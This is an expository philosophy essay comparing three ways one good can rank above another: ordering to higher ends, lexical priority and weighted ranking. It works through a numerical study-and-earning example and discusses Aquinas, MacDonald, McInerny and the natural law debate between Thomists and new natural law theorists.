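# Three structures for a hierarchy of goods: ordering to higher ends, lexical priority and weighted ranking

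## Three ways one good can rank above another

A hierarchy of goods ranks the things people have reason to want, such as food, money, friendship and knowledge. Philosophers have proposed such hierarchies since antiquity, but they have not always meant the same thing by "higher". Some mean that people seek the lower good for the sake of the higher, as a student might earn money to study. Others mean that no amount of the lower good is worth as much as even a little of the higher. Still others mean only that the higher good counts for more when a person adds everything up, so that it usually, but not always, outweighs the lower.

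Much of the argument about these structures concerns Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274), an Italian Dominican friar who taught theology in Paris. In the *Summa theologiae* and other works, he gave Christian thought a foundation in Aristotle's philosophy. Thomism is the school of his followers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Aquinas* (2022), it runs from late medieval defenders such as John Capreolus, through a papal call for its revival in 1879, to the many varieties of the twentieth century.

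### Final goods, instrumental goods and subordinate ends

Someone asked why it is good to help people in need may answer that helping satisfies their needs. Asked what is good about that, they may answer that it pleases the people being helped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses this chain of questions to show that the explanation has to stop somewhere, at a thing whose goodness does not come from the goodness of anything else. From here on, a final good means something a person wants for its own sake, whether or not it also serves something further. An instrumental good is something a person wants only for what it brings about, as almost everyone wants a bus ticket.

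Many writers use "intrinsic" where this terminology has "final". Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns against confusing the two, because whether people value a thing as an end or as a means is a different question from whether its goodness lies in the thing itself or comes from elsewhere. The structures below concern ends and means.

A good can be chosen for itself and also serve something further. In *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, Aristotle sorts the objects of choice into three groups. People choose wealth, flutes and instruments generally for the sake of something else. They choose honour, pleasure, reason and the virtues partly for the sake of happiness, but also for themselves, because they would still choose each of them if nothing resulted from it. Happiness alone is always chosen for itself and never for the sake of anything else, which makes it what Thomists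 call the ultimate end.

Aquinas adopts this division in an article of the *Summa theologiae* titled *Whether honesty is the same as virtue*, where "honesty" has the old sense of whatever deserves honour. He writes that some things attract us even if they bring us no further good, and that we also want them because they lead to a more perfect good. Virtue is his main example, and he quotes Cicero, who adds truth and knowledge. A good of this sort is a subordinate end, but it is still a final good because we want it for its own sake.

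### Ordering to a higher end

In ordering to a higher end, a person seeks a lower good for the sake of a higher one, and the higher good determines whether, how and how much to seek the lower. In Aristotle's example, bridle-making falls under riding, and riding under strategy, because riders need bridles and generals need cavalry. A bridle-maker must ask the rider what shape a bridle should have. Aristotle gives politics the same authority over the other branches of knowledge in a city, since it determines which of them citizens should learn and "up to what point".

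Ordering to higher ends has a bare form and a richer one, and critics of hierarchies sometimes attack the bare form as if it were the only one. In the bare form, the lower good has no worth of its own. *In what the Good of Poverty consists*, a chapter of Aquinas's *Summa contra Gentiles*, describes riches this way. Means get their goodness from their end, so riches are good as far as they support the body, help other people and in those ways serve virtue. If they exceed that measure and get in the way of virtue, Aquinas counts them as evils. In *Of The Vices Opposed To Liberality*, he says that the right amount of wealth is what a person's condition of life requires, just as the right dose of medicine is what health requires.

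The richer form is the ordering of subordinate ends, which are wanted both for themselves and for a higher end. Without happiness as a further goal, a bridle or a coin would lose its point, while friendship or knowledge would keep some. We therefore can't safely apply everything Aquinas writes about money to these goods. In the question on *Concupiscence*, he argues that someone who wants a thing as an end wants it without limit, as a person who wants health wants greater health more. Someone who wants a thing as a means wants only as much as suits the end, so those who seek riches for the necessities of life want a limited amount. Both descriptions fit a subordinate end, because its own attraction gives a reason to want more of it and the higher end gives a reason to stop somewhere.

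### Lexical priority

Under lexical priority, a person compares options on the higher good first and considers the lower good only if the options tie on the higher one, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters are the same. If each option is a pair (h, l), with h the amount of the higher good and l the amount of the lower, then (h, l) beats (h′, l′) when h is greater than h′, or when h equals h′ and l is greater than l′. Any advantage in h, however small, therefore outweighs every advantage in l.

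Philosophers have several names for related ideas. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, illustrates "trumping" with the use of one's limbs and eating chocolate. If the first trumps the second, no quantity of chocolate could equal the use of even a little finger. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, call a good A strongly superior to a good B when any amount of A is better than any amount of B. They call A weakly superior when some sufficient amount of A is better than any amount of B, which allows a very small amount of A to be worse than some amount of B. If the use of one's limbs is only weakly superior, enough chocolate might outweigh the use of a little finger, though no amount would outweigh the use of a leg.

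Lexical priority implies strong superiority and is a slightly stronger condition. Strong superiority compares an amount of one good with an amount of the other. Lexical priority also applies when two options both contain plenty of the higher good and differ only slightly in how much of it they contain.

Under the lexical rule, the lower good need not serve the higher one. For example, chocolate does nothing for the fingers. The lower good still has worth, because it decides between two options that tie on the higher good.

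### Weighted ranking

In a weighted ranking, each good has a weight, and a large enough gain in a lower good makes up for a loss in a higher one. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give the example of someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen. If the Copenhagen trip is extended by enough days, the preference will probably reverse, other things being equal. They call this pattern the Archimedean property, after the property of the real numbers that enough copies of any positive number, however small, add up to at least any other number, however large. Applied to goods, it means that for any amount of the higher good, some amount of the lower good is at least as good.

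Some weighted sums lack this property. If the lower good's contribution levels off below a ceiling, no amount of the lower good can match a large enough amount of the higher good, and the formula gives weak superiority even though it has weights. In a weighted ranking in the sense used here, the lower good's contribution must be able to grow past any level.

In a weighted ranking, calling one good higher than another means only that it has a larger weight. A person would give up a unit of the higher good only for a large amount of the lower one, but some amount would always be enough.

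### Incommensurable and incomparable

Weights raise the question of whether two goods have any common measure. Chang traces the word "incommensurable" to the Pythagoreans' discovery that no ratio of whole numbers gives the length of a square's diagonal in terms of its side. Aristotle later applied the word to values that no single unit can measure, and Chang recommends keeping to this use. Two goods are incomparable, by contrast, if neither is better than the other and they are not equal.

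Incommensurable goods can still be compared. A person can rank them by importance without a unit for measuring how far apart they are. Or the person may have a rough unit, precise enough to judge one good "much better" than another but not "twice as good".

The distinction clears up a long-standing confusion in natural law ethics, the tradition that bases morality on human nature and its flourishing. In *Value Comparability in Natural Law Ethics*, Shea (2022) points out that both sides of the dispute agree that the basic human goods, such as life, knowledge, friendship and religion, have no common unit. They disagree about whether those goods can be compared at all. Traditional Thomists, whom Shea calls classical natural law theorists, hold that human goods form an objective hierarchy under one ultimate end. New natural law theorists, including Germain Grisez, John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and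 Robert George, hold that the basic goods have no objective ranking. Shea argues that the goods can be compared, but that calling one more important means only that it ranks higher other things being equal, not that it overrides the rest in all circumstances. A defender of hierarchy therefore need not accept lexical priority.

Usage of "incommensurable" varies. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, two things are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, which is close to what "incomparable" means here. The standard example there, from Joseph Raz, is a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, where neither career seems better. If the two were equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be. Chang concludes from such cases that there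 is a fourth relation, "on a par", besides better, worse and equal. Shea leaves that relation aside because the main positions in natural law ethics do not use it.

Incommensurability affects each structure differently. An exact weighted ranking needs a rate of exchange between the goods, and Chang notes that no such rate exists without a common unit. Lexical priority needs only an order within each good and an order between them. It is also compatible with a common unit, so ranking one good lexically first does not imply that the goods are incommensurable. Ordering to a higher end needs no common unit either. A rider can tell a bridle-maker what to make without measuring bridles and riding on one scale.

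### A worked example: study and earning

The structures can produce nearly the same behavior. Suppose a student has ten hours a day to divide between study and paid work. Let s be the hours of study and m the money earned, counted in units of one hour's pay, so that at first s + m = 10.

One student weighs the two goods by maximising 3√s + 2√m, where s is hours of study and m is hours of work. The square roots mean that each further hour of either adds less than the hour before, and the larger coefficient on √s makes study the higher good. The total is greatest when the last minute of study adds as much as the last minute of work. This requires 3/(2√s) = 1/√m, so m is four ninths of s, and the student studies for 6.9 hours and works for 3.1.

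Another student earns only to be fit to study, and maximises s × min(1, m/3), where "min" picks the smaller of the two numbers. Three units of pay buy the food needed for a day's study. With only two units, the student is hungry, and each hour of study achieves two thirds as much as a well-fed hour. Two hours of work therefore leave the equivalent of 8 × 2/3, or about 5.3, well-fed hours of study. Three hours of work leave 7, and four leave 6, because the fourth unit of pay doesn't improve the student's study. This student therefore studies for 7 hours. An observer comparing the two students' days would see a difference of about five minutes.

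If hourly pay triples, each hour of study costs the weigher three units of income instead of one. The weigher therefore shifts time to work until there are four hours of work for every three of study, which cuts study to 4.3 hours. The instrumental chooser now needs only one hour of work to pay for food, so study rises to 9 hours.

This test's weakness is that the weigher's response to a pay rise depends on the formula. Someone who maximised 3 log s + 2 log m would study six hours at either rate of pay, and a weigher whose interest in money declined faster as their earnings grew would study more after the pay rise, much like the instrumental chooser. A drop in study is therefore good evidence that the student wants money for more than food, but an increase has several possible explanations.

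A third student ranks study lexically first. This student would study all ten hours if there were no need to eat, but ten hours of study without food yield nothing. The lexical ranker therefore compares divisions of the day by the good hours of study they yield, the same s × min(1, m/3), and considers money only to break ties. No ties arise, because exactly one division yields the most study at each rate of pay. The lexical ranker chooses 7 hours of study and then 9, as does the student who cares nothing for money in itself.

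We need a case where extra income doesn't affect study to tell the lexical ranker from the purely instrumental chooser. Suppose a relative offers two extra units of money at the end of the day, and the money can neither improve the food nor shorten tomorrow's work. The lexical ranker wants it, because the options tie on study and one has more money. The purely instrumental chooser is indifferent, because 7 × min(1, 5/3) is still 7. If the surplus were a distraction, as Aquinas thinks riches often are, the instrumental chooser would turn it down.

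The weigher also takes the spare money, but accepts an offer that the other two refuse. At the original pay, the weigher's best day scores about 11.4, the same as a day with no study and 32.5 units of money. The weigher will give up the whole day's study for anything above 32.5 units.

| | Study at first | Study after pay trebles | Spare income that leaves study untouched | 33 units for a day without study |
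|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weigher | 6.9 hours | 4.3 hours | wants it | accepts |
| Purely instrumental chooser | 7 hours | 9 hours | indifferent | refuses |
| Lexical ranker who must eat | 7 hours | 9 hours | wants it | refuses |

The table covers only the bare form of ordering to a higher end. If the example were playing the violin instead of earning, a student might play because it clears the head for study, but would play even if it didn't. Offered an extra fifteen minutes with the violin without any loss to study, this student would accept, as a lexical ranker would. The two differ in their reasons for playing, which can't be determined from their choices on such days.

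### Four questions that tell the structures apart

1. Why does the person want the lower good? In an ordering to a higher end, at least part of the answer is the higher good. Lexical priority and weighted ranking are rules for comparing options, and they hold whether or not the lower good does anything for the higher.

2. Is more of the lower good always better? With other things equal, it is under lexical priority and weighted ranking. A bare instrument is worth having only up to the measure its end requires. A subordinate end remains attractive in itself beyond that point, although the higher end still governs how much of it to pursue.

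3. Can enough of the lower good buy a loss of the higher? A weigher has a price and a lexical ranker has none. Someone who wants the lower good purely as an instrument will give up hours of study for food, but only because the food yields more study than it costs. For subordinate ends the answer does not follow from the ordering alone, since "for the sake of" gives the reason for seeking a good and sets no rate of exchange.

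4. Does the slightest gain in the higher good override the lower? Under lexical priority it does, even if the gain is one minute of study and the loss is a fortune. In a weighted ranking a slight gain justifies only a slight sacrifice. A bare instrument has no worth of its own to set against the gain. Where the lower good is a subordinate end, a person can seek friendship partly for the sake of wisdom without leaving a friend's bedside for one more page.

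## What it means to want one good for the sake of another

Aristotle uses his example of bridle-making, riding and generalship to rank goals. He argues that the goal of a ruling activity is preferable to the goals of the activities under it, because people pursue the lower goals for the sake of the higher. He says this holds whether the goal is a product, such as the general's victory, or an activity that people engage in for itself.

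The Thomist hierarchy depends on this step from "for the sake of" to "better". The step is hard to dispute with bridles, because nobody would want a bridle if nobody wanted to ride. It is less obvious with goods that Aristotle thinks people choose both for their own sake and for happiness. Someone who values honour and understanding might prefer happiness only because it includes them, as a diner might prefer a whole meal to one of its courses. We could not infer from that preference how honour and understanding rank against each other. A Thomist therefore has to explain what the "for the sake of" relation is, and why a single end should stand at the top of the hierarchy.

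### Useful, pleasant and honourable goods

In *Whether goodness is rightly divided*, an article of the *Summa theologiae*, Aquinas classifies goods by comparing desire to a body moving towards a place. A useful good is like a point along the way, because desire passes through it to something else. An honourable good is like the destination, because a person wants it for its own sake. The pleasant is like the body's rest on arrival, because it is the enjoyment of having what one wanted.

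These are aspects of goods, and one thing can have several of them. Bitter medicine is merely useful. Some pleasures are desirable only because they please, and these can do harm. Aquinas explains in his discussion of honesty that virtue has all three aspects, because it deserves honour, the virtuous person enjoys it, and it leads to happiness. He thus uses "useful" narrowly for goods that are only instrumental and widely to include subordinate ends, and he calls virtue useful in the wide sense.

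Aquinas thinks the word "good" applies first to the honourable, then to the pleasant, and last to the useful. This order puts final goods above instrumental ones, but it doesn't rank two honourable goods, such as friendship and knowledge, against each other.

### Why desire has to stop somewhere

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Practical Reason*, medieval philosophers generally agreed that people act for a final end but disagreed about how. Aquinas sets out his version in *Man's Ultimate End*, the question that opens the part of the *Summa* on human action. He argues that there is an ultimate end, that each person has only one, and that people want everything else for its sake.

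Suppose someone gets up early to walk to work, walks to get exercise, and exercises to be healthy. Aquinas says that such a chain has a beginning in two orders. Health comes first in the order of intention, because wanting health makes the person want the rest. Getting up comes first in the order of execution, because the person has to do it before anything else. Without a beginning in the order of intention, the person would have no reason to want any of the steps, and if the order of execution had none, deliberation would go on forever and the person would never begin.

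Aquinas allows some series to continue without limit, because their members do not depend on a first member. One can always add another unit to a number, and one can will something, will that one wills it, and so on. A person who wills to will health still has health as the end, so the repeated acts of will add no further ends. In the walker's chain, by contrast, each step would lose its point without the next.

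The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe objected that people often do things for no particular end. Aquinas had already considered the case of a man who strokes his beard while thinking about something else. He replied that such movements belong to a man but are not properly human actions, which come from a deliberate act of will. In *Ultimate Ends in Practical Reasoning*, MacDonald (1991) answers Anscombe with the same restriction, limiting the claim that people act for an end to what they do for reasons.

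Even so, the conclusion is only that each chain of reasons ends in something the person wants for itself, which MacDonald calls a "weak ultimate end". Some of a person's chains could end in friendship, for example, and others in music.

### Why there should be only one ultimate end

Aquinas gives three arguments that nobody can have two ultimate ends at once. The main one is that what a person wants as an ultimate end is a complete good, which leaves nothing further to desire. If a second good outside it were still worth wanting, the first would not have been complete. His second argument is that willing begins from something people desire by nature, and nature tends towards one thing. The third is that actions get their kind from their ends, so all the objects of the will, which belong to one class as desirable, must have one first principle.

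Anscombe suspected a fallacy here. Every train terminates at some station, but it does not follow that all trains terminate at the same station. Likewise, if every action has some end, it does not follow that there is one end all actions share.

Neither Aristotle nor Aquinas has to infer a single highest end from the fact that each chain of ends stops. Finnis (1985), in *Practical Reasoning, Human Goods and the End of Man*, reads Aristotle's opening argument as a conditional: if there is one end for which people want all the others, that end is the highest good. Aristotle defends that condition only later, when he describes happiness as a life that lacks nothing. Aquinas likewise argues for a single end from what a complete good would have to be.

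But he avoids the fallacy by giving "ultimate" a stronger meaning, that of satisfying every desire. A chain of reasons can stop at a game of chess, which nobody thinks satisfies every desire. Germain Grisez objected on these grounds that people do always act for something they want for itself, but it need not be the complete good of the human person. McInerny (2003), in *Hierarchy and Direction for Choice*, replies on the Thomist side that Aquinas knew there were many final goods, and held that only the pursuit of complete fulfilment moves people to act. This reply restates the disputed claim without giving Grisez a new reason to accept it.

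MacDonald's defence is better, though it proves less. He calls an end that fulfils all of a person's rational desires a "strong ultimate end". A person with several final goods will find that some of them conflict, and a fully rational person will work out how they fit into one life, which is then a single end. MacDonald's example is Albert Schweitzer, who felt drawn to both science and music. Once he had chosen science, Schweitzer could still recognise that music was worth pursuing for itself, but it would no longer be one of his own ends. On this account, "everyone has one ultimate end" describes a fully rational person rather than how people generally behave, so someone who drifts between unrelated projects does not refute it.

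A single ultimate end can include several goods. Augustine reports that some philosophers named pleasure, tranquillity, natural advantages and virtue as the ultimate end, and Aquinas answers that they took the four together as one complete good. MacDonald calls such an end an aggregate, as opposed to a "monolithic" end like the hedonist's pleasure. Finnis makes the stronger claim that the end must be complex. He replies to the argument from the unity of human nature that this nature has many capacities, each with its own good, so an end with the unity of human nature must also have its complexity.

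### Why people want everything for its sake

Aquinas next argues that people want everything they want for the sake of the ultimate end. They want things only because they see them as good. If something is not the complete good, a person must want it as tending towards the complete good, because a beginning is always directed towards its completion. He adds that lesser goods attract us only because the ultimate end attracts us first, just as a stick moves a stone only because a hand moves the stick.

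Aquinas lists three apparent exceptions to the claim that people want everything for the sake of an ultimate end. People joke and play with no serious purpose, they study theoretical sciences for the sake of knowing, and nobody thinks about the ultimate end all day. He replies that play has no purpose outside the player, but the pleasure or rest it gives is part of the player's good, and the player's complete good is the ultimate end. Knowledge is also part of that complete good.

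Finnis gives a reason to think that this holds of every good. However worthwhile a good is, we can ask whether a life with it would be fully satisfactory, even if we cannot describe such a life. Asking this reminds us that no particular good is the whole, and it gives each good a further attraction as a contribution to the whole. A critic could accept this and still deny that people play chess because of that further attraction. Finnis shows that every good has a place in a complete life, but Aquinas makes the stronger claim that goods attract people only through that life.

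Aquinas answers the objection about attention by saying that a traveller need not think of the destination at every step, because the force of the original intention remains in each later desire. We can test for this intention by asking what the traveller would do if the route became uncertain. A traveller who would choose the fork that leads to the destination, or turn back on learning that a bridge was down, is walking for the sake of the destination, whatever he or she is thinking about. Similarly, a person can study or rest for the sake of a good life without thinking of it, as long as he or she would do something else if studying or resting began to spoil that life.

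Unlike travellers, who have usually chosen a destination, many people have never settled what their lives are for. Aquinas accounts for them by distinguishing the concept of an ultimate end from the thing in which someone looks for it. Everyone wants their own fulfilment, but some look for it in riches and others in pleasure, just as everyone with a sense of taste likes sweetness but some prefer wine and others honey. He says that the sweetest thing is the one that pleases the best taste, and that the most complete good is likewise the one that people with well-ordered affections desire.

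A miser therefore also wants everything for an ultimate end, so the three arguments do not by themselves rank friendship above money. Aquinas gets his ranking from his further view that the complete good is God, whom people attain by knowing and loving him. Scholars dispute how much of his ethics depends on that view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aquinas’ Moral, Political, and Legal Philosophy* treats it as theology separable from his moral philosophy, but acknowledges that very many Thomists take it as the foundation.

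### Four readings of "for the sake of"

Wanting a bridle for the sake of riding may not involve the same relation as wanting friendship for the sake of happiness. Interpreters of Aristotle have proposed four accounts of what "for the sake of" means, which differ in the kind of worth they give the lower good.

In the simplest case, the lower good produces the higher. McInerny gives the example of a golfer who enters a charity tournament to raise money for needy children. The practice, the drive to the course and the round all help to benefit the children. If a thing does nothing for us except produce something else, it is worth only as much as its product, and we lose nothing by skipping it when we can get the product without it. Most of us would stop flossing if it did nothing for our teeth. But a subordinate end, which we also want for itself, can produce a further good too, as golf does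 for this golfer, who would play on other days with no charity involved.

Some of Aristotle's cases don't fit the idea that a lower good produces a higher one, because it is odd to think of happiness as a result that appears after the honour, pleasure and virtue are over. In *Aristotle on Eudaimonia* (1974), J. L. Ackrill proposed that one thing can be for the sake of another by being part of it. Putting is for the sake of golf, and golf may be for the sake of a good holiday, but in each case the first is part of the second rather than a means of producing it. On this reading the lower good keeps all of its own worth, because having such parts is what makes the whole good. The whole is better than any one part, but that doesn't make any part better than another. This suits new natural law theorists such as Finnis, who identifies the ultimate end with "integral human fulfilment", a combination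 of many goods.

McInerny rejects Ackrill's reading. He says that putting simply is golf, or a piece of it, so saying that one putts for the sake of golf adds nothing. He thinks the phrase has a use only when one thing helps to bring about another thing outside it, as a good putt on the seventeenth green helps a player finish with a low score. This seems too strict. A player asked why she is studying a slope of grass can sensibly answer that she is playing golf. Aquinas himself uses the language of part and whole when he says that the complete good includes theoretical knowledge. McInerny's better point is that a collection of parts gives no guidance when we have to choose between them.

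Richard Kraut, in *Aristotle on the Human Good* (1989), adds that the higher good also regulates the lower good that helps produce it. Riding needs bridles, and it also sets the standard for making them. Susan Sauvé Meyer, in *Living for the Sake of an Ultimate End* (2011), treats regulation as central to the relation. A lower good can be fully worth having for itself even when a higher good determines when and how far to pursue it. Regulation can be partial. McInerny reports Aquinas's comment that politics determines whether people in a city should study geometry, but not how they should draw conclusions from its premises.

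Regulation without any contribution seems too weak to account for wanting one good for the sake of another. Traffic law regulates a journey, but nobody travels for the sake of traffic law. Kraut's double condition, which McInerny adopts, avoids this problem.

He also thinks that regulation by a higher good affects what the lower good is. In the film *The Perfect Storm*, a fishing crew who already have a catch sail into a lethal storm for more. McInerny denies that they are courageous, because daring that prudence does not govern is recklessness. On this view, the lower good cannot exist without the higher good that limits it. That may be true of courage, but it is less plausible for music, which remains worth hearing even when someone listens at the wrong time.

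The fourth account is that the lower good approximates the higher. Gabriel Richardson Lear defends it in *Happy Lives and the Highest Good* (2004). Aristotle thought that animals reproduce in order to share in the eternal as far as mortal things can. Lear argues that morally virtuous action is for the sake of contemplation in a similar way, because grasping the truth about what to do comes close to contemplation. The lower good then has its worth in itself, since the resemblance lies in the action, and it keeps that worth even if no contemplation follows. But its worth depends on a pattern that the higher good realises more fully.

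In *Whether goodness is rightly divided* and the articles after it, Aquinas says that everything desires God by desiring its own perfection, because the perfections of things are likenesses of God. He also gives contemplation first place in this life because it is a beginning of the vision of God. Finnis replies that, by Aquinas's own account, perfect happiness will include justice, practical wisdom and friendship. The active virtues are therefore also beginnings of that happiness, and resemblance alone gives contemplation only a weak claim to first place.

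### MacDonald on specifying an end

In his account of Aquinas, MacDonald distinguishes ends that serve a higher end as instruments, means, constituent parts and specifications. A specification makes a vague end definite. For example, someone who wants political power may decide to run for mayor, and winning would be what having power amounts to for that person. A parent can love her children for their own sake and also because loving them is part of living well, and the second reason doesn't weaken the first.

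In a later article, MacDonald (2007) argues that for Aquinas the starting points of practical reasoning are highly abstract. A person begins with the intention to be happy, reasons that happiness consists in some balance of pleasure and virtue, and chooses to live that way. Deliberation thus helps us decide what our ends are as well as how to reach them. MacDonald concludes that Aquinas's foundations in ethics are "thin". If so, a bare desire for the complete good does little to rank goods, and a traditional Thomist has to find their order in an account of what human fulfilment consists in.

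### The end as the measure of the means

For Thomists, an end regulates the means to it, so people seek an end without limit but a means only as far as the end requires. This rule underlies Aquinas's remarks on riches. It comes from Aristotle's *Politics*, where it explains that trade aimed at money for its own sake never reaches a limit because it treats money as an end when it ought to be a means.

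Aquinas illustrates the rule with a physician in *Whether in loving God we ought to observe any mode*, where "mode" means a due measure. The physician sets no limit on how healthy the patient should be, and chooses the dose that makes the patient healthiest. A larger dose is then as much a mistake as a smaller one. The limit on medicine comes from its effect on health, not from weighing the value of medicine against the value of health.

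For Aquinas, the love of God has the place that health has in medicine, so a person cannot love God too much. A person can still pray or fast too much, because the inner act of love is an end, while the outward acts that express it are means and need a measure. In *Whether, in this life, perfection consists in the observance of the commandments*, he applies this to the counsels, the optional practices of religious life such as giving up marriage or worldly business. The counsels serve love by removing what hinders it, and a person's perfection lies in the love. The twentieth-century Thomist Reginald Garrigou-Lagrange follows him closely in *Christian Perfection*, observing that no doctor sets out to restore half of a patient's health.

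Health is the physician's end, but it is not the patient's ultimate end. Someone who wants to live well may reasonably accept a little less health in order to care for a sick parent. An intermediate end is therefore "without limit" only within the art that aims at it, and someone who pursues it for the sake of a higher end must judge how much of it to seek.

### The ladder of goods

Aquinas applies the rule to a whole series of goods in *Whether virginity is unlawful*. Following Aristotle, he divides goods into external goods such as riches, goods of the body, and goods of the soul. External goods serve the body, and bodily goods serve the soul. Among the goods of the soul, those of the active life serve those of the contemplative life. He says right reason requires using each good in the measure that suits the good above it. A person who gives up possessions for the sake of health, or of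 contemplating the truth, therefore acts reasonably, even though the possessions would otherwise be good to have.

He does not specify in this article whether the lower goods produce the higher, form part of them or resemble them. Food and shelter produce a higher good by keeping a body alive, while abstaining from sexual pleasure helps by leaving a person freer to contemplate. At each step of the ladder, the higher good is the measure for the lower.

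The right amount of a good can be none. Aquinas argues that complete abstinence, though it seems extreme, can fit Aristotle's view that virtue lies in a mean between excess and deficiency, because reason determines the mean, not quantity. He compares the magnanimous person, who aims at extremely great things but keeps to the mean by aiming at them as he should. Someone who avoids all pleasures because he loathes pleasure as such has the vice of being "insensible", whereas the virgin gives up one kind of pleasure for the sake of something higher, without regarding that pleasure as bad.

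A second objection is that nature requires the human race to reproduce just as it requires each person to eat. Aquinas replies that each person has to eat, because one person's eating can't keep another alive, but the duty to have children falls on the community as a whole. Some people can meet it while others devote themselves to contemplation, just as some soldiers guard the camp while others carry the standards or fight. The right amount of a lower good can therefore differ from person to person, even though the order of the goods is the same for everyone.

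## How traditional Thomists say the hierarchy guides choice

In Aquinas's hierarchy, people should take each good in the measure that suits the good above it. Robert George, one of the new natural law theorists, doubts that a hierarchy can settle a hard choice between final goods, and he has asked Thomists to explain in detail how it would work across a set of cases. McInerny wrote his essay on hierarchy in reply.

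### George's dilemma

George (1992) discusses a golfer who sees a child drowning in a water hazard and can save the child without risk, but would lose an hour's play. He is answering the legal scholar R. George Wright, who thought that if life and play have no common measure, a choice between them must be arbitrary. George replies that the golfer plainly has to save the child, because the Golden Rule defeats his reason for playing on. He denies that the duty arises because life is the better good. In his view, each basic good is an ultimate reason for acting, and its appeal does not derive from anything more fundamental by which life and play could be measured.

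George does accept some rankings. He puts final goods above instrumental ones, goods that the mind grasps above merely sensory ones, and a fuller realization of a good above a meager one. The dispute is only about the final goods that make up human happiness, such as life, play, knowledge and friendship.

McInerny reports that George objects to ranking those goods by posing a dilemma. If life outranks play, it seems that nobody should play golf, because there is always a famine somewhere. Common sense holds that people ordinarily have no duty to give up their own pursuits to save lives in distant places, so a hierarchy that imposed one would be fanatical. If the hierarchy does not impose such a duty, its defender needs a principle for deciding when to choose life over play and when we need not, and George thinks the hierarchy does not supply one.

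### McInerny's answer

The philosopher Mark Murphy finds in George and Finnis a challenge to defenders of hierarchy, who must show either that the basic goods are commensurable or that incommensurable goods can still be ordered. McInerny starts from this challenge and takes the second option. He agrees with George that final goods differ in kind and have no common unit, and he shares George's dislike of attempts to maximize a total.

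For support he turns to Aristotle's argument against Plato's single Form of the Good. The Platonists posited no Form of number above the individual numbers, because numbers come in an order of earlier and later. Aristotle thought that goods are ordered too, and so have no single Form. A good person, a good quality and a good relation are good in different ways, but the person's goodness comes first, and the others are good in relation to it. The argument shows that things can have an order without having a common nature, but not that friendship and knowledge have such an order.

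Murphy belongs to the new natural law camp, but he points out that George cannot object to rankings as such, because George thinks each person should form a plan of life that gives some basic goods priority over others. If a ranking that someone adopts can guide choices, a natural ranking with the same structure would guide them in the same way. This is a fair answer to the complaint that hierarchies give no guidance, but it shows only that a natural hierarchy would give as much guidance as a personal plan does. For example, a musician who has put music first still has to judge when to stop practising and visit a sick brother.

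A hierarchy founded on human nature would have an advantage over a personal one because it would exist before the choice and could inform it. In *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez (1983) concedes to the theologian Richard McCormick that people adopt a hierarchy when they choose, but says that by then the time for moral judgment has passed.

McInerny holds that a person can reason about a choice between two final goods only when one of them is a necessary or expedient means to a better one. A means is necessary if the end cannot be reached without it, and expedient if the end would be harder to reach or less satisfactory without it. The person choosing must therefore work out which good is for the sake of the other, and then ask what the higher good requires in the situation. The lower good still has worth of its own, but the higher good regulates whether and how to pursue it.

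Sometimes two goods seem to serve each other. A philosophy professor may value family life because it supports the search for wisdom, and also do philosophy to feed the family. McInerny replies that philosophy feeds the family as a job. The job serves the family, and the goods of family life serve the pursuit of truth, so the order is not circular.

Aquinas works through the case of polygamy most fully, in the Supplement to the *Summa theologiae*. He says that the principal end of marriage is having children, its secondary end is the shared life of the spouses, and it also signifies the union of Christ and the Church. A man with several wives can have children just as well. But he cannot easily satisfy the requests of all of them, and people who share a role, as the wives do, tend to quarrel. Aquinas concludes that polygamy breaks the secondary precepts of natural law but not the primary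 ones, and that God exempted the biblical patriarchs from the secondary precepts when the need for children took priority.

Few people outside the tradition would accept this verdict, but it shows how the method works. When two ends of marriage conflict, the principal end regulates the secondary one. Even here, the principal end prevails only when it is in jeopardy, and the ranking does not determine when that is. McInerny leaves that question to prudence, the virtue of judging well what to do in particular circumstances. He relies on the trained judgment of a person who knows the order of the ends, rather than on the principle George wanted for such cases.

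### Why one need not pray all day

If contemplation and worship are the best goods, it is not obvious why anyone should spend time on the others. McInerny calls this the "domination" objection and gives two replies. First, higher goods do not cancel the claims of lower ones. Honoring one's parents is an obligation in its own right and part of one's happiness. The obligation to honor God is more important, but natural law requires only that it have the foremost place when a person fits the hierarchy to his or her circumstances. Second, religion depends on the lower goods, because family life gives people the moral and intellectual education they need to worship well.

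The appeal to dependence is the weaker of these replies. It would justify only as much family life as religion needs, which would make family life a mere instrument. The claim that lower goods impose requirements of their own is stronger, because it gives a reason to visit one's parents even when the visit does nothing for one's prayers. But it gives no guidance on whether to spend a free evening visiting them or praying.

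McInerny accepts this looseness, describing the hierarchy as a framework that people can fill in countless ways, according to their talents and opportunities. Someone with no gift for politics still owes others justice, and someone who can't study philosophy can still put contemplation first by reflecting on works of art, talking with friends or praying. The hierarchy rules out a life with no place for justice or worship, but it does not settle whether someone should become a butcher or a baker.

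### The golfer and the common good

McInerny explains why the golfer must stop by appealing to the common good rather than to a ranking of life above play. Following Aquinas, he says that a family or a political community is a whole whose members can also act on their own account. A soldier on leave is not taking part in the army's operations, but the leave refreshes him for duty and so serves the army's victory. The good of the army even requires that soldiers sometimes rest. The golfer likewise plays both for his own sake and for the sake of what he does with his family and fellow citizens. But when a necessary part of the common good is in danger, as when a fellow citizen may die, the individual's good has to give way.

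This principle does not follow from Aquinas's ladder of external goods, bodily goods and goods of the soul. Suppose the person beside the pond is a philosopher absorbed in contemplation. The ladder ranks contemplation above bodily life, but the philosopher has to go into the water just as the golfer does. The duty to rescue depends on ranking common goods above private ones, while the ladder ranks kinds of goods, and a person could accept either ranking without the other. McInerny has therefore added a premise, though it is a long-standing one in Thomism. Aquinas writes that "the common good of many is more Godlike than the good of an individual."

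The added premise also applies to the case only with a further assumption. The child's life is primarily the child's own good, and McInerny brings it under the common good by treating a fellow citizen's life as a necessary part of that good. This leaves it unclear what the golfer owes a foreign child. If the principle covers everyone, it is again open to the charge of fanaticism, because someone's life is always in danger somewhere.

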